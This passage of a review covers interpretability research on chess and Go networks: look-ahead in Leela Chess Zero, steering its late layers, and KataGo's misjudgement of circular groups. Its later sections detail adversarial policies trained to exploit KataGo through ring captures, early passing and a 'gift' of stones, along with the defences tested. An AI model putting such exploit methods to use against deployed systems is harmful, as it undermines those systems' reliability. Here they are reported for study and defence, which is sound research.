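| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(The journal article prints the last score as 7 of 15, but the gain of 6 percentage points that it gives only fits 7 of 16.)

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

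Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make the result overwhelmingly significant. That standard error looks too small. Scores rose by at least one puzzle on eight concepts and fell by at least one on two, and with that average, the standard error across concepts can't be less than about 0.32. The gain would still be unlikely to come from luck alone, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

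The bigger problem is that the grandmasters had no comparison group. Some of the weaker networks trained on random positions for comparison, but no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero games and then took the same test. After seeing a round of strange solutions, a strong player may simply start to look for strange moves. The researchers mention this possibility, but argue that players at this level look for unobvious ideas anyway. The puzzles may also have varied in difficulty. Since the score measures agreement with AlphaZero, it can't show whether the grandmasters became better at chess.

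One concept shows how partial the understanding was. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first puts it on g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. This seemingly wasteful detour weakens Black's king by drawing the pawn forward. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better, whereas the same sacrifice loses without the weakness.

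Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but the grandmaster was surprised to see them combined. They called a plan in another puzzle on this concept "not natural". Their score rose from zero out of four puzzles to two out of four. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using tactical threats to improve one's own pieces and restrain the opponent's, but they admit that this description may miss part of the idea and that it isn't obvious what the example positions have in common.

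It seems that people can learn to use some of what AlphaZero knows without being able to say what it is. Automatically generated explanations don't yet describe this knowledge well either. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) tested whether the ideas in language models' explanations of chess moves also applied to new positions. The models did poorly, often because they described surface features of the board. A method that looks for properties present after one move and absent after another nearly tripled their average score.

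### Human concepts that fade in deeper layers

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, were more pessimistic and concluded that deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations. They probed four layers of Ruoss and colleagues' 270-million-parameter transformer for six human concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (squares deep in enemy territory where a pawn protects the knight). Their best method reached up to 85% accuracy in the early layers. By layer 15, close to the output, accuracy was typically 50–65%, where 50% is chance.

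A concept can become unreadable even if the network uses no concepts that people lack. This transformer takes in a position and one candidate move and estimates the chance of winning after that move. The later layers have to produce that estimate, and once they have taken a knight outpost into account, they no longer need to record that it was there. McGrath and colleagues found that some concepts, including threats, also became less readable in AlphaZero's later layers. They suggested that these layers had either used the information and discarded it or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

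The probes were also weak. There were only about 100 standard positions per concept, compared with the tens of thousands that McGrath and colleagues used, and each layer supplies 1,024 activations per token. One of the three methods used the activations of all 79 tokens, while the other two used only one token. In principle, the first method could have roughly matched the others by ignoring the other 78 tokens. It scored 57–67% on standard chess, against 71–86% for the others, so it failed to learn to use information that was clearly there.

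The high scores in early layers are hard to interpret too, because Lomasov and colleagues report no results for the raw board or an untrained network. Two of the six concepts are about advancing pawns on one side of the board. The transformer's input includes the move it chose, and if that move takes a pawn from a2 to a4, detecting the concept with a probe requires hardly any chess knowledge.

Human concepts don't generally fade in other networks. Schut and colleagues tested AlphaZero's late layers on strategic themes from the same collection of positions that Lomasov and colleagues used. Their concept vectors ranked a position with the theme above one without it in 90–92% of new comparisons. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) notes that possession of both bishops is most readable in AlphaZero's middle to late layers. *Chessformer*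 (2026), which presents a newer transformer design for chess, describes many interpretable features, including ones for forks, pins and lesser-known patterns. These networks differ from the one Lomasov and colleagues studied, so the findings don't refute their result, but they make weak probes and discarded information the likelier explanations for it.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested their probes on 240 expert-labelled positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares so that memorised openings are no help. Probes trained on standard chess did worse on these, by 4 to 11 percentage points with the best method. The researchers attribute this to memorised patterns in the network, but a probe trained on so few standard positions could easily fail to transfer even if the network's own representation transferred. The network's playing strength is better evidence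 for their view. They report that it falls from a rating of about 2750 in standard chess to near amateur level in Chess960. Much of the network's skill does seem to depend on familiar arrangements of the pieces, but it could still rest on concepts that people understand.

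## How Leela Chess Zero chooses a move

Anyone can download the networks of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. Researchers have therefore been able to study how a network gets from a position to a move, as well as which chess concepts it contains.

Studies of Leela mostly examine the policy network alone, without the tree search that makes the program superhuman. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues report a Lichess rating of over 2600 for the network. Sandmann and colleagues ran the same network on Lichess as a bot that played only other bots and chose its first five moves partly at random, and got ratings between 2099 and 2306. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) study a newer Leela network and use the word "master" rather than "grandmaster", because nobody has tested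 any of these networks at slow, classical time controls.

### One token per square

The network is a transformer, but its tokens are the 64 squares of the board instead of pieces of text. In the version Jenner and Sandmann studied, each square has a list of 768 numbers. At the input, the list describes what is on the square now and what was there in the seven previous positions. Fifteen layers then update all 64 lists.

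Each layer has two steps. In the attention step, 24 "attention heads" move information between squares. Each head computes a weight for every ordered pair of squares (64 × 64 = 4,096 in all), which determines how much information one square receives from the other. In the feed-forward step, 1,024 units process each square separately. Both steps add their results to the square's list, which works as a running total.

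Squares far apart on a chessboard can be a single move apart, as opposite corners are for a bishop. *Chessformer* describes how Leela's newer networks handle this by adding a second set of attention weights, computed from the whole position, that can follow the ways pieces move. In one example, the ordinary weights from a white rook's square pick out the important pieces, and the added weights pick out squares a rook's move away. Together they point to a pinned black knight that the rook can attack. The design made Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger and led to tournament wins over Stockfish.

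The output step gives every possible move a score. From the final list of each square, the network computes one vector for the square as a starting point (s) and one for it as a destination (t). For a move from square a to square b,

score(a→b) = s(a)·t(b)

probability of a move = e^score ÷ (sum of e^score over all legal moves)

A move's score therefore depends directly on only two squares. Its probability also depends on the scores of all its rivals.

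### Signs of look-ahead

A strong human player looks ahead to what will happen after a move. A network could do something similar, or it could rely on many rules of thumb about what good moves look like. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues searched for evidence of lookahead in Leela. They guessed that if the network represents a future move, it does so on that move's squares.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" starts with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a known best continuation. It drops the puzzles that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, because rules of thumb were probably enough for those, and keeps the remaining ones that the full network got right, which leaves about 22,500. In its main example, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives mate on h4 on the third move, counting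 each side's turn as a move.

For each puzzle, the researchers made a corrupted copy with one small change, such as an added or missing piece. They chose changes that had a large effect on Leela's answer but a small effect on the weaker network's. Then they ran Leela on the original puzzle and patched in activations from the corrupted copy, one square and one layer at a time.

The altered square mattered most in the early layers, and the square where the first move lands mattered most in the last layers. Both results follow from the network's design. But in the middle layers, the square where the third move lands stood out. In the example, this is h4, which the rook has not yet reached. Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive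 of the 61 remaining squares lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

This information has to get from h4 to g6 to affect the first move, and one attention head moves much of it. Head 12 in layer 12, or L12H12, often has a large weight from the third move's landing square to the first move's. When the researchers set that one weight to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, enough to lower a 50% probability to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. The effect of the single weight is striking because the network computes about 1.5 million attention weights for a position.

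Other heads seem to compute what a piece can do after it moves. From the attention patterns of the model's 360 heads, the researchers identified 22 that follow knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. If the third move is a rook move, for example, the rook heads might pick up what the rook attacks from its new square. When the researchers blocked the matching heads from carrying information out of that square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles with longer solutions. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

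Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move from the network's activations on the current position. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights.

Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles were a favourable sample. All had a single best line that Leela found. In 83% of them, compared with only 47% of the original puzzles, the first two moves landed on the same square, usually because the opponent captured a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker where the squares differed. The 92% is not an estimate of how often Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game.

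### How far ahead and in which positions

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns. Probes could still find the landing squares of these moves, but less accurately the further ahead the move was. For the seventh move, they did only somewhat better than probes on a random network, so the seventh move seems to be near the limit.

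The mechanism also varies with the position. L12H12 mattered most in three-move puzzles where the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed. When all three moves land on different squares, no single head stood out. L12H12 was especially important when the line ended in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, mattered more in longer lines without a mate. At least part of the mechanism is general, though, since L12H12 responds to two moves on one square followed by a move elsewhere, whether these are moves one to three or three to five.

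Jenner and colleagues had tested only single lines of play. Cruz also found 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves a probability of around one half each. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, as one would expect if the network compares the two continuations. Such a comparison is closer to a real search than following one promising line.

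Cruz says the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network that had learned "sacrifice, recapture, rook mates" as a single three-move pattern might also mark the rook's landing square and use that mark to choose its move. The evidence that Leela uses information about future moves is very good, because interventions on that information change its choice. The evidence that it follows a general procedure is much weaker. Nanda and colleagues wrote out such a procedure for modular addition, but nobody has done so for Leela.

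### A move from every layer

Sandmann and colleagues used a method called the logit lens to find what move the same network would play if it stopped early. To read a move after layer 5, they set the outputs of all later layers to zero and passed what was left through the normal output step. They kept the later layers' rescaling of activations because the output step needs it.

These cut-off networks played a tournament with 400 games between each pair. The layers are numbered from 0 to 14, so the full network has one more layer than the version that stops after layer 13.

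| Move read after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 9 | 1055 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 |

Strength rises quickly up to layer 5, hardly changes for several layers, and then rises sharply. The last three layers add 1,151 points, or 60% of the total gain. The final layer alone adds 598, enough for the full network to score about 97% against the version without that layer.

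This method can understate what the middle layers do. Jenner and colleagues found the information about the third move in those layers. Training required only the last layer to produce activations that the output step can use, so a middle layer can hold valuable information that this method reads badly or not at all.

One puzzle illustrates how the preferred move changes. Black is to move and can sacrifice a knight on g3 with check. After a pawn takes the knight, Black's rook mates on h6.

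| Move read after | Most probable move | Its probability | Probability of the knight sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Queen to f2 | 24% | 7% |
| Layer 4 | Queen takes b2 | 28% | 0.4% |
| Layer 6 | Knight to g3, check | 27% | 27% |
| Layer 9 | Queen to g1, check | 49% | 19% |
| Layer 12 | Rook to h6 | 52% | 28% |
| Layer 13 | Knight to g3, check | 49% | 49% |
| Full network | Knight to g3, check | 88% | 88% |

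The early layers favour captures, then checks. At layer 12, the most probable move is the rook move that gives mate in the solution, but played one turn too early. The probability of the correct move rises and falls from layer to layer instead of increasing steadily. Across 10,000 positions from ordinary games, the ranking of moves in the middle layers was also only weakly related to the final ranking.

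### Forgotten puzzles

Sometimes an earlier layer of the network solves a puzzle but the full network gets it wrong. Sandmann and colleagues call these puzzles "forgotten". They collected 8,648 of them to compare with 23,601 that the full network solved, using much the same filters as Jenner and colleagues. They also required the network to give each of the player's later moves in the solution a probability above 50% once the correct first move had been played. Of the forgotten puzzles, 45.6% end in checkmate.

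One of the 15 earlier readings per puzzle could be right by luck, but in 63.4% of forgotten puzzles the solution still ranked first after the final layer's attention step, so the last feed-forward step must have overturned it. The look-ahead mechanism also still worked on these puzzles. The landing square of the third move mattered in the same layers as before, the single weight in L12H12 still had an outsized effect, and probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

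Leela also has a value output, which estimates the chances of winning and shares the same 15 layers as the policy output. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the wrong move the policy chose.

Of the solutions the network dropped, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and most begin with a check or a capture. In 68.3% of cases, the network chose a quiet move instead. The researchers suspected that its late layers are biased toward safe play, which is sensible in ordinary games.

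To measure this, they used the same Stockfish scoring functions as McGrath and colleagues, including the ones for king safety and threats. For each layer they calculated

preference = sum over legal moves of (probability of the move × change in the concept's score)

If a layer gives a 70% probability to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 30% to one that worsens it by 40, its preference for king safety is 14 − 12 = +2. Early and middle layers tended to favour moves that made threats and exposed the enemy king. Later layers put more weight on protecting Leela's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

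### Steering the network towards risk

The researchers then changed the preference directly. Using 10,000 positions from ordinary games, they calculated which direction in activation space after a given layer would most increase the full network's preference for a concept. During a puzzle, they added or subtracted a multiple of that direction on all 64 squares.

The best setting applied a change after layer 13 that made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats. It raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4% on a general set of 10,000, and it recovered 71.7% of the separate collection of forgotten puzzles. Changes in random directions did much worse.

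This is good causal evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the forgetting, but I would not read the 71.7% as the share of cases it explains.

Judging by the percentages for the general set, it contained roughly 450 forgotten puzzles and 690 that no layer had solved. Steering fixed about 280 of the forgotten puzzles and 240 of the unsolved ones, but broke 129 that the network had got right. Nearly half of the puzzles it fixed therefore had no earlier correct answer to restore. Puzzles reward bold moves, so a push towards boldness would help on many of them even without restoring an earlier answer.

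Steering towards aggression after layer 2 worked almost as well as steering after layer 13. In the forgotten puzzles that steering after layer 2 recovered, about three quarters of the improvement still appeared in the final layer, which fits the idea that the final layer overrides the earlier ones. It also means that steering can correct an error at a different layer from the one that causes it. Sandmann and colleagues say they have no precise account of how the network implements its preference for safety.

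Getting better at puzzles doesn't necessarily make a network better at chess. When Miłosz and colleagues trained the newer network further on puzzles alone, it made the largest tactical gains in their study but lost about 260 Elo points. They also found that the original network ranked the solution second in 71% of the puzzles it failed.

The final layer helps on other positions. If the program reads its move from layer 13 instead, it gets only 76.7% of the previously solved puzzles right. The training goal did not favor the mistakes either. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. The mistakes probably come from a habit that helps in most training positions but carries over to rare ones where it does harm.

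Search corrects nearly all of this damage, so forgotten puzzles are only a minor weakness of the superhuman player, though they are a serious one for the network alone. The program finds the right first move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when it can search 8 positions, 92.0% with 128, and 99.1% with 2,048.

### Replacing the layers with features

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to describe the computation in every layer instead of looking for one kind of mechanism. They studied BT4, a larger Leela network that represents each square with 1,024 numbers. For each feed-forward step, they trained a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts the step's output from its input instead of reconstructing its activations. For each attention step, they trained a similar replacement whose features also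 show which square the information came from. Each replacement has 16,384 features but uses only 30 per square.

Three chess players, with ratings from above 1000 to above 2100, scored the activations of features and neurons from 1 to 5 for how consistent they looked. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and BT4's feed-forward neurons 2.05. The gap is large, though there were only three raters. Cammarata's case for reading neurons directly doesn't seem to apply easily to this network, at least for people looking at one neuron at a time.

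The researchers also wrote rules to describe some features and checked how well they fit. One feature marks the opponent's knights, and its rule fits perfectly. The rule for another feature describes checks that force the loss of a rook or queen. This rule fit 71.5% of the feature's activations, but the feature was active in only 11.6% of the cases the rule covers. It may detect a narrower pattern that nobody has managed to describe.

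To explain a move, Lin and colleagues remove active features one at a time and record how the move's probability changes. They keep the most influential features and connect two of them if removing the earlier one changes the later one enough. They call the resulting circuit a reasoning pathway. One puzzle has the same solution as Jenner's, a knight sacrifice on g6 followed by rook mate on h4. Its pathway contains rook-attack features on h4 and a later feature that passes information from h4 back to g6. This supports the earlier finding with a different method and a different network.

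### A checkmate that the network ranks second

The most detailed example is a mate-in-one puzzle that BT4 gets wrong, though it solves 99.6% of such puzzles without search. It gives the mating move, queen takes h7, a probability of only 28.8%, slightly less than it gives a pawn capture on g7.

The mate works because White's bishop on d3 also covers h7, so the black king can't take the queen. Three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry this information from d3 to h7. When the researchers masked the attention from d3 to h7 in all three, the probability of the mate fell only to 23.4%. Steering against the same features more strongly reduced it to 0.7%.

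Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy, with features in several layers doing similar work. This is plausible, because the three features write to very similar directions in activation space. However, the stronger steering subtracts each feature's contribution twice, which leaves the same amount with the opposite sign. Suppose five features each add 1 to a signal that the bishop covers h7. Removing three leaves 2, but reversing three leaves 2 − 3 = −1, a signal in the opposite direction. The collapse shows that the network uses this direction, but not that these three features normally supply most of the signal.

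The mate also depends on a black knight on g7, which blocks Black's rook on f7 from defending h7. One feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends along its row, and it is active on g7 but not on h7. When the researchers copied its activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook defended that square too, the probability of the mate fell from 28.8% to 9.3%. This intervention is more convincing because a chess player would predict the result from the feature's description.

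The largest effect came from ablating a feature that marks the player's own pawns and seems unrelated to the mate. The researchers ablated it on g2, where White has a pawn.

| Move | Original position | Pawn taken off g2 | Pawn feature ablated on g2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, mate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7, check | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

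The feature is in the first layer and only detects pawns, so ablating it is nearly the same as taking the pawn off the board. This shows that the pawn holds the network back from the mate, but not why. Lin and colleagues propose that the pawn makes White's queen and king look secure, which biases the network towards cautious moves. They tested two parts of this explanation. Steering a feature related to queen exchanges raised the probability of the mate by 3.6 percentage points, and moving a feature for rook threats from g2 to g7 lowered the probability of the pawn capture from 35.8% to 32.6%. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but they are tiny compared with a jump of 62 points, so most of the pawn's effect must come from other mechanisms.

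### Separate features for rival moves

Across many positions, Lin and colleagues also compared the 100 features that most influenced the network's first choice of move with the 100 that most influenced its second. They measured overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both sets. The overlap averaged 7.05%, or about 13 shared features out of 187. It was only 1.6% where the network strongly preferred one move, and 13.7% where both moves used the same piece.

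Features for the same move also affect one another much more than they affect features for a rival move. In positions where the network was confident, removing a feature changed later features in the same pathway by 67.1% on average, and those in the rival move's pathway by 1.8%. BT4 seems to evaluate different moves mostly in parallel. The design of the output step encourages this, because each move's score is computed from its own start and end squares.

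The moves compete at the end, when the network turns their scores into probabilities. Ablating the pawn feature raised the mate's score from 2.04 to 3.53. If nothing else had changed, the mate's probability would have risen to about 64%. It reached 90.6% because the scores of the two main competing moves also fell, from 2.26 to −0.79 and from 1.95 to −2.24. An explanation of why the network plays the mate therefore has to include why it doesn't play the other moves, even though most of the features behind those moves are different.

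This fits the modest readings of "emerges from the whole" better than the strong one. Individual attention heads and features in Leela have functions that people can identify and test, and some matter a great deal in particular positions. But no component found so far determines the choice by itself. Several layers can carry the same information, a late layer can overturn a correct answer, and a move's probability depends on every rival move.

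### How much stays unexplained

None of the four studies measures what share of Leela's play its findings explain. The closest figure comes from Lin and colleagues, whose replacements account for more than 60% of the variation in the output of every step they imitate. The least accurate ones, mostly for attention steps in the middle layers, may miss up to 40%. Errors could also build up across the 30 replaced steps, and the researchers report no games or puzzles played with all the replacements in place.

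Even if the replacements were perfect, most of their features would still need to be interpreted. BT4's replacements have 491,520 features in total, and the paper lists checked rules for 21. Lin and colleagues found that language models still have difficulty describing the rest reliably, and that many features are easier to understand as part of a pathway than alone.

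## Go networks that beat professionals and misjudge circular groups

With search, Leela Chess Zero solves nearly all of its forgotten puzzles. The best-known mistake of Go networks is much harder to correct. KataGo, an open-source program that plays Go better than any professional, loses to amateurs who get it to build a large ring of stones.

KataGo follows AlphaZero's design, in which a network guides a tree search and learns from self-play. Go programmers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the strongest KataGo network of 2022 played about as well as a top-100 European player when it used no search, and was superhuman with only 128 visits. In 2026 Shin Jin-seo, one of the best professionals, took a two-stone head start against KataGo and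 won two of three games.

### Liberties, ladders and rings

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and two touching stones have six. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group takes the whole group off the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

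A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, cannot be captured, because the opponent would have to fill both at once.

A ladder is a chase in which the attacker repeatedly reduces a group to one liberty and the defender adds a stone to get a second. The chase zigzags diagonally across the board, often for dozens of moves, until the group reaches the edge and is captured. But if one of the defender's stones already lies in the path, the group connects to it and escapes. A player therefore has to check for stones on the far side of the board before starting a ladder.

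A group can also form a closed loop, usually with some enemy stones inside. The same capture rule applies to these groups as to any other.

Until recently, nearly all strong Go programs used convolutional networks, like the image classifiers. Each layer computes the new values for a point from the 3-by-3 patch around it, so information moves one point per layer. In Leela Zero, another open-source Go program, each block contains two such layers, and information needs at least nine blocks to cross the board. A judgement about a large group has to come together over many layers. (KataGo also pools some information from the whole board.)

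### How Leela Zero judges a ladder

In KataGo, ordinary code works out ladders and passes the result to the network. Leela Zero's network receives only the positions of the stones over the last eight turns and whose turn it is, so it had to learn about ladders in training. A 2023 study examined how Leela Zero's network alone, without search, judges ladders.

The network has 40 blocks with 256 channels each. A channel is the map of one unit's activations across the board. Many channels keep the same meaning over many blocks. Some store the positions of each player's stones, and channel 166 closely resembles the final move probabilities.

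A pass has no point on the board, and the network stores its value mainly along the top edge, with a small contribution from the third row from the bottom. This suggested that the network would give passing a higher probability in one of a position's four rotations, even though the four are equivalent under the rules. The probability was two to three times as high, which would have been hard to guess from watching the program play.

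The ladder experiments used 50 pairs of boards that differed in whether a defending stone blocked the ladder's path. The network typically gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 40% without the blocking stone and 3% with it. The study then used patching to copy activations from the blocked board into the open one. Copying only channel 118 in the first five blocks produced 80% of the change in log probability, enough to lower the probability from 40% to about 6%. The next most important channel produced 16%. Channel 118 accounts for 1,805 numbers in those five blocks, out of about 3.7 million that all 40 blocks produce.

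However, channel 118 seems to signal that a stone lies in a certain diagonal direction, and later layers use this signal if there is a ladder. The channel isn't a ladder detector, because moving a stone so that there was no longer a ladder changed the move probabilities completely but left the channel almost the same. It covers only one of the four diagonal directions, and similar channels cover the other three.

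The source of the signal was much harder to trace. A set of 154 combinations of channel and block accounted for only about 40% of the signal's effect, and the information spreads out again after the early blocks. The ladder judgement thus passes through a narrow bottleneck that researchers can find and manipulate, but the computation before and after it is distributed.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

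Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict the replies. The first adversary beat KataGo, when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too early. The researchers blocked that trick with a hand-written rule and trained again. The new adversary learned to capture circular groups, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

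| KataGo's visits per move | Games played | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer.

The adversary is otherwise bad at Go. It ranked as a novice on a public server, and *Human games*, a page of game records from the project, describes how a novice on the team beat it convincingly.

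In a typical game, the adversary plays poor moves and soon falls far behind. It leaves a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of stones, and the adversary gradually surrounds the ring. In one analysed game, KataGo could have saved its ring at any time before move 189, with moves that someone with a few months' experience might find. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the ring is captured.

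More search helps only to a degree, because the search depends on the network. If the network rates a ring as safe, the search is unlikely to explore ways of saving it. In eight of ten positions from games against an earlier version of the adversary, 500,000 visits were enough to find a winning move. But in five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, KataGo still chose the losing move after a billion visits.

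The adversary also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, without training against either. Even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

People can learn the strategy too. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) calls Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, an amateur. Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then played a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help, winning 14 of 15 games. Pelrine also beat the bot after giving it nine free stones. A professional with that head start would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used ring attacks against several more programs.

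### Opening the ring

Wang and colleagues studied the error inside the network by comparing pairs of positions that differ in whether a ring is closed. In one pair from a real game, changing the colour of a single stone opens the ring. The change doesn't affect which groups are safe, how many liberties they have or what the best moves are, and it alters the score by at most one point. Yet KataGo's network evaluates the two positions very differently.

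The researchers subtracted one set of activations from the other. In layer 26 of about 40, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the entire board, although only one stone had changed. Earlier layers showed nothing comparable. The same channels stood out in a pair of positions the researchers made by hand, and more faintly in a pair where the ring was safe anyway. The channels looked normal in a control pair where the ring was already open in both positions.

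The same channels also changed in a later version of KataGo that had trained on ring positions. This is good evidence that they carry information about closed rings, but they may not cause the misjudgement. On a ring position, the two versions gradually begin to differ after about layer 11 and differ strongly from around layer 16. Wang and colleagues also only observed these channels and didn't patch them from an open-ring position into a closed-ring one, the kind of test that gave convincing evidence for channel 118 in Leela Zero.

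### Counting the same liberties again

David Wu, who created KataGo, thinks the network counts a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone, adding each stone's own liberties along the way. He suggested this in *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, an online discussion of the attack.

In a chain of 20 stones with three liberties, totals travel along the chain in both directions. The count at each stone is the sum of the totals from both sides and that stone's own liberties. Nothing more comes in at the ends, so every count settles at three, which is correct.

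If the chain closes into a ring that still has three liberties, the totals keep growing because the ring has no end. After 40 steps they have gone round twice, so a stone with no liberties of its own receives six from each side, for a count of 12. That count makes a group that the opponent could capture in three moves look quite safe.

A correct method would have to track which stones it had already counted. Wu argues that training puts little pressure on the network to learn such a method, because large rings in danger probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are common and fit within the reach of a few layers, so they shouldn't cause the same problem.

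The evidence that closed rings cause the error is strong. Wu found that opening the ring removes the misjudgement, even if the stones inside remain surrounded, and that it makes no difference whether the liberties lie inside or outside the ring. He also saw the misjudgement in Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, which were trained separately.

The counting mechanism is much less certain. Wu was more than 70% confident in the general picture but said he had no direct confirmation. KataGo's network receives liberty counts from hand-written code, so a simple miscount of liberties can't fully explain the error. Wu suspected that the network counts eyes in the same faulty way. That would explain its confidence, since a group with several eyes is safe no matter what surrounds it.

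The mechanism is unconfirmed, but the short description "KataGo evaluates large closed rings as safe" predicts what KataGo will do. Pelrine could use it to win games without running the network. The strongest reading of "emerges from the whole" is therefore false for this part of KataGo's behaviour.

### Defences up to 2026

In December 2022 Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions. By May 2023 the original adversary lost all 400 test games against KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

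Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each of them.

| Defence | Successful attack | Defender's visits | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same network | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| More such positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
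| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with few stones inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same network | Long ring, from a new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer in place of the convolutional network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack works without circular groups. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because a rule forbids repeating earlier positions.

In the nine-round defence, KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers but not the last one. The attacks differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it, but these differences hardly matter to a human defender. KataGo seems to have learned about particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule. The training did provide some protection, since the new attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

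The transformer result bears most directly on Wu's explanation. Attention can connect distant points in one step, so a transformer doesn't have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, puts the transformer program at about the level of the strongest professionals, and the program won two of three games against professionals. Yet with 512 visits it lost 2.5% of its games against the original adversary, which had trained only against convolutional networks.

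Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause. A transformer could still learn the same faulty count, because that count is simple and nearly always works. But the result points more towards the other half of Wu's explanation, that rings are rare in self-play.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. Compared with a convolutional network, it reduced the success rate of ring attacks from 70% to 24% and raised accuracy on ladders from 59% to 80%. It may still be vulnerable to new attacks, as were Tseng and colleagues' defended networks, which did well only against attacks they had trained on.

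KataGo released transformer networks in mid-2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, reports much stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. That is no evidence that the new networks judge circular groups correctly, since the older ones misjudged such groups even though they were superhuman too.

### Splitting an evaluation among the stones

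Ladders and rings are a small part of Go, and understanding them doesn't explain why KataGo outplays professionals. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2023) attempts to explain KataGo's general judgement of a position by splitting the evaluation into contributions from sets of stones.

They express White's chance of winning as log odds, v, which is zero when the chances are even. For two stones, A and B, the interaction is

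I(A, B) = v(both) − v(A only) − v(B only) + v(neither)

If v is 0 with neither stone, 0.5 with A, 0.3 with B and 2.0 with both, the interaction is 1.2, the part of the evaluation that appears only when both stones are present. The same idea extends to larger sets of stones. Zhou and colleagues added a second kind of interaction, which takes effect when at least one stone in a set is present.

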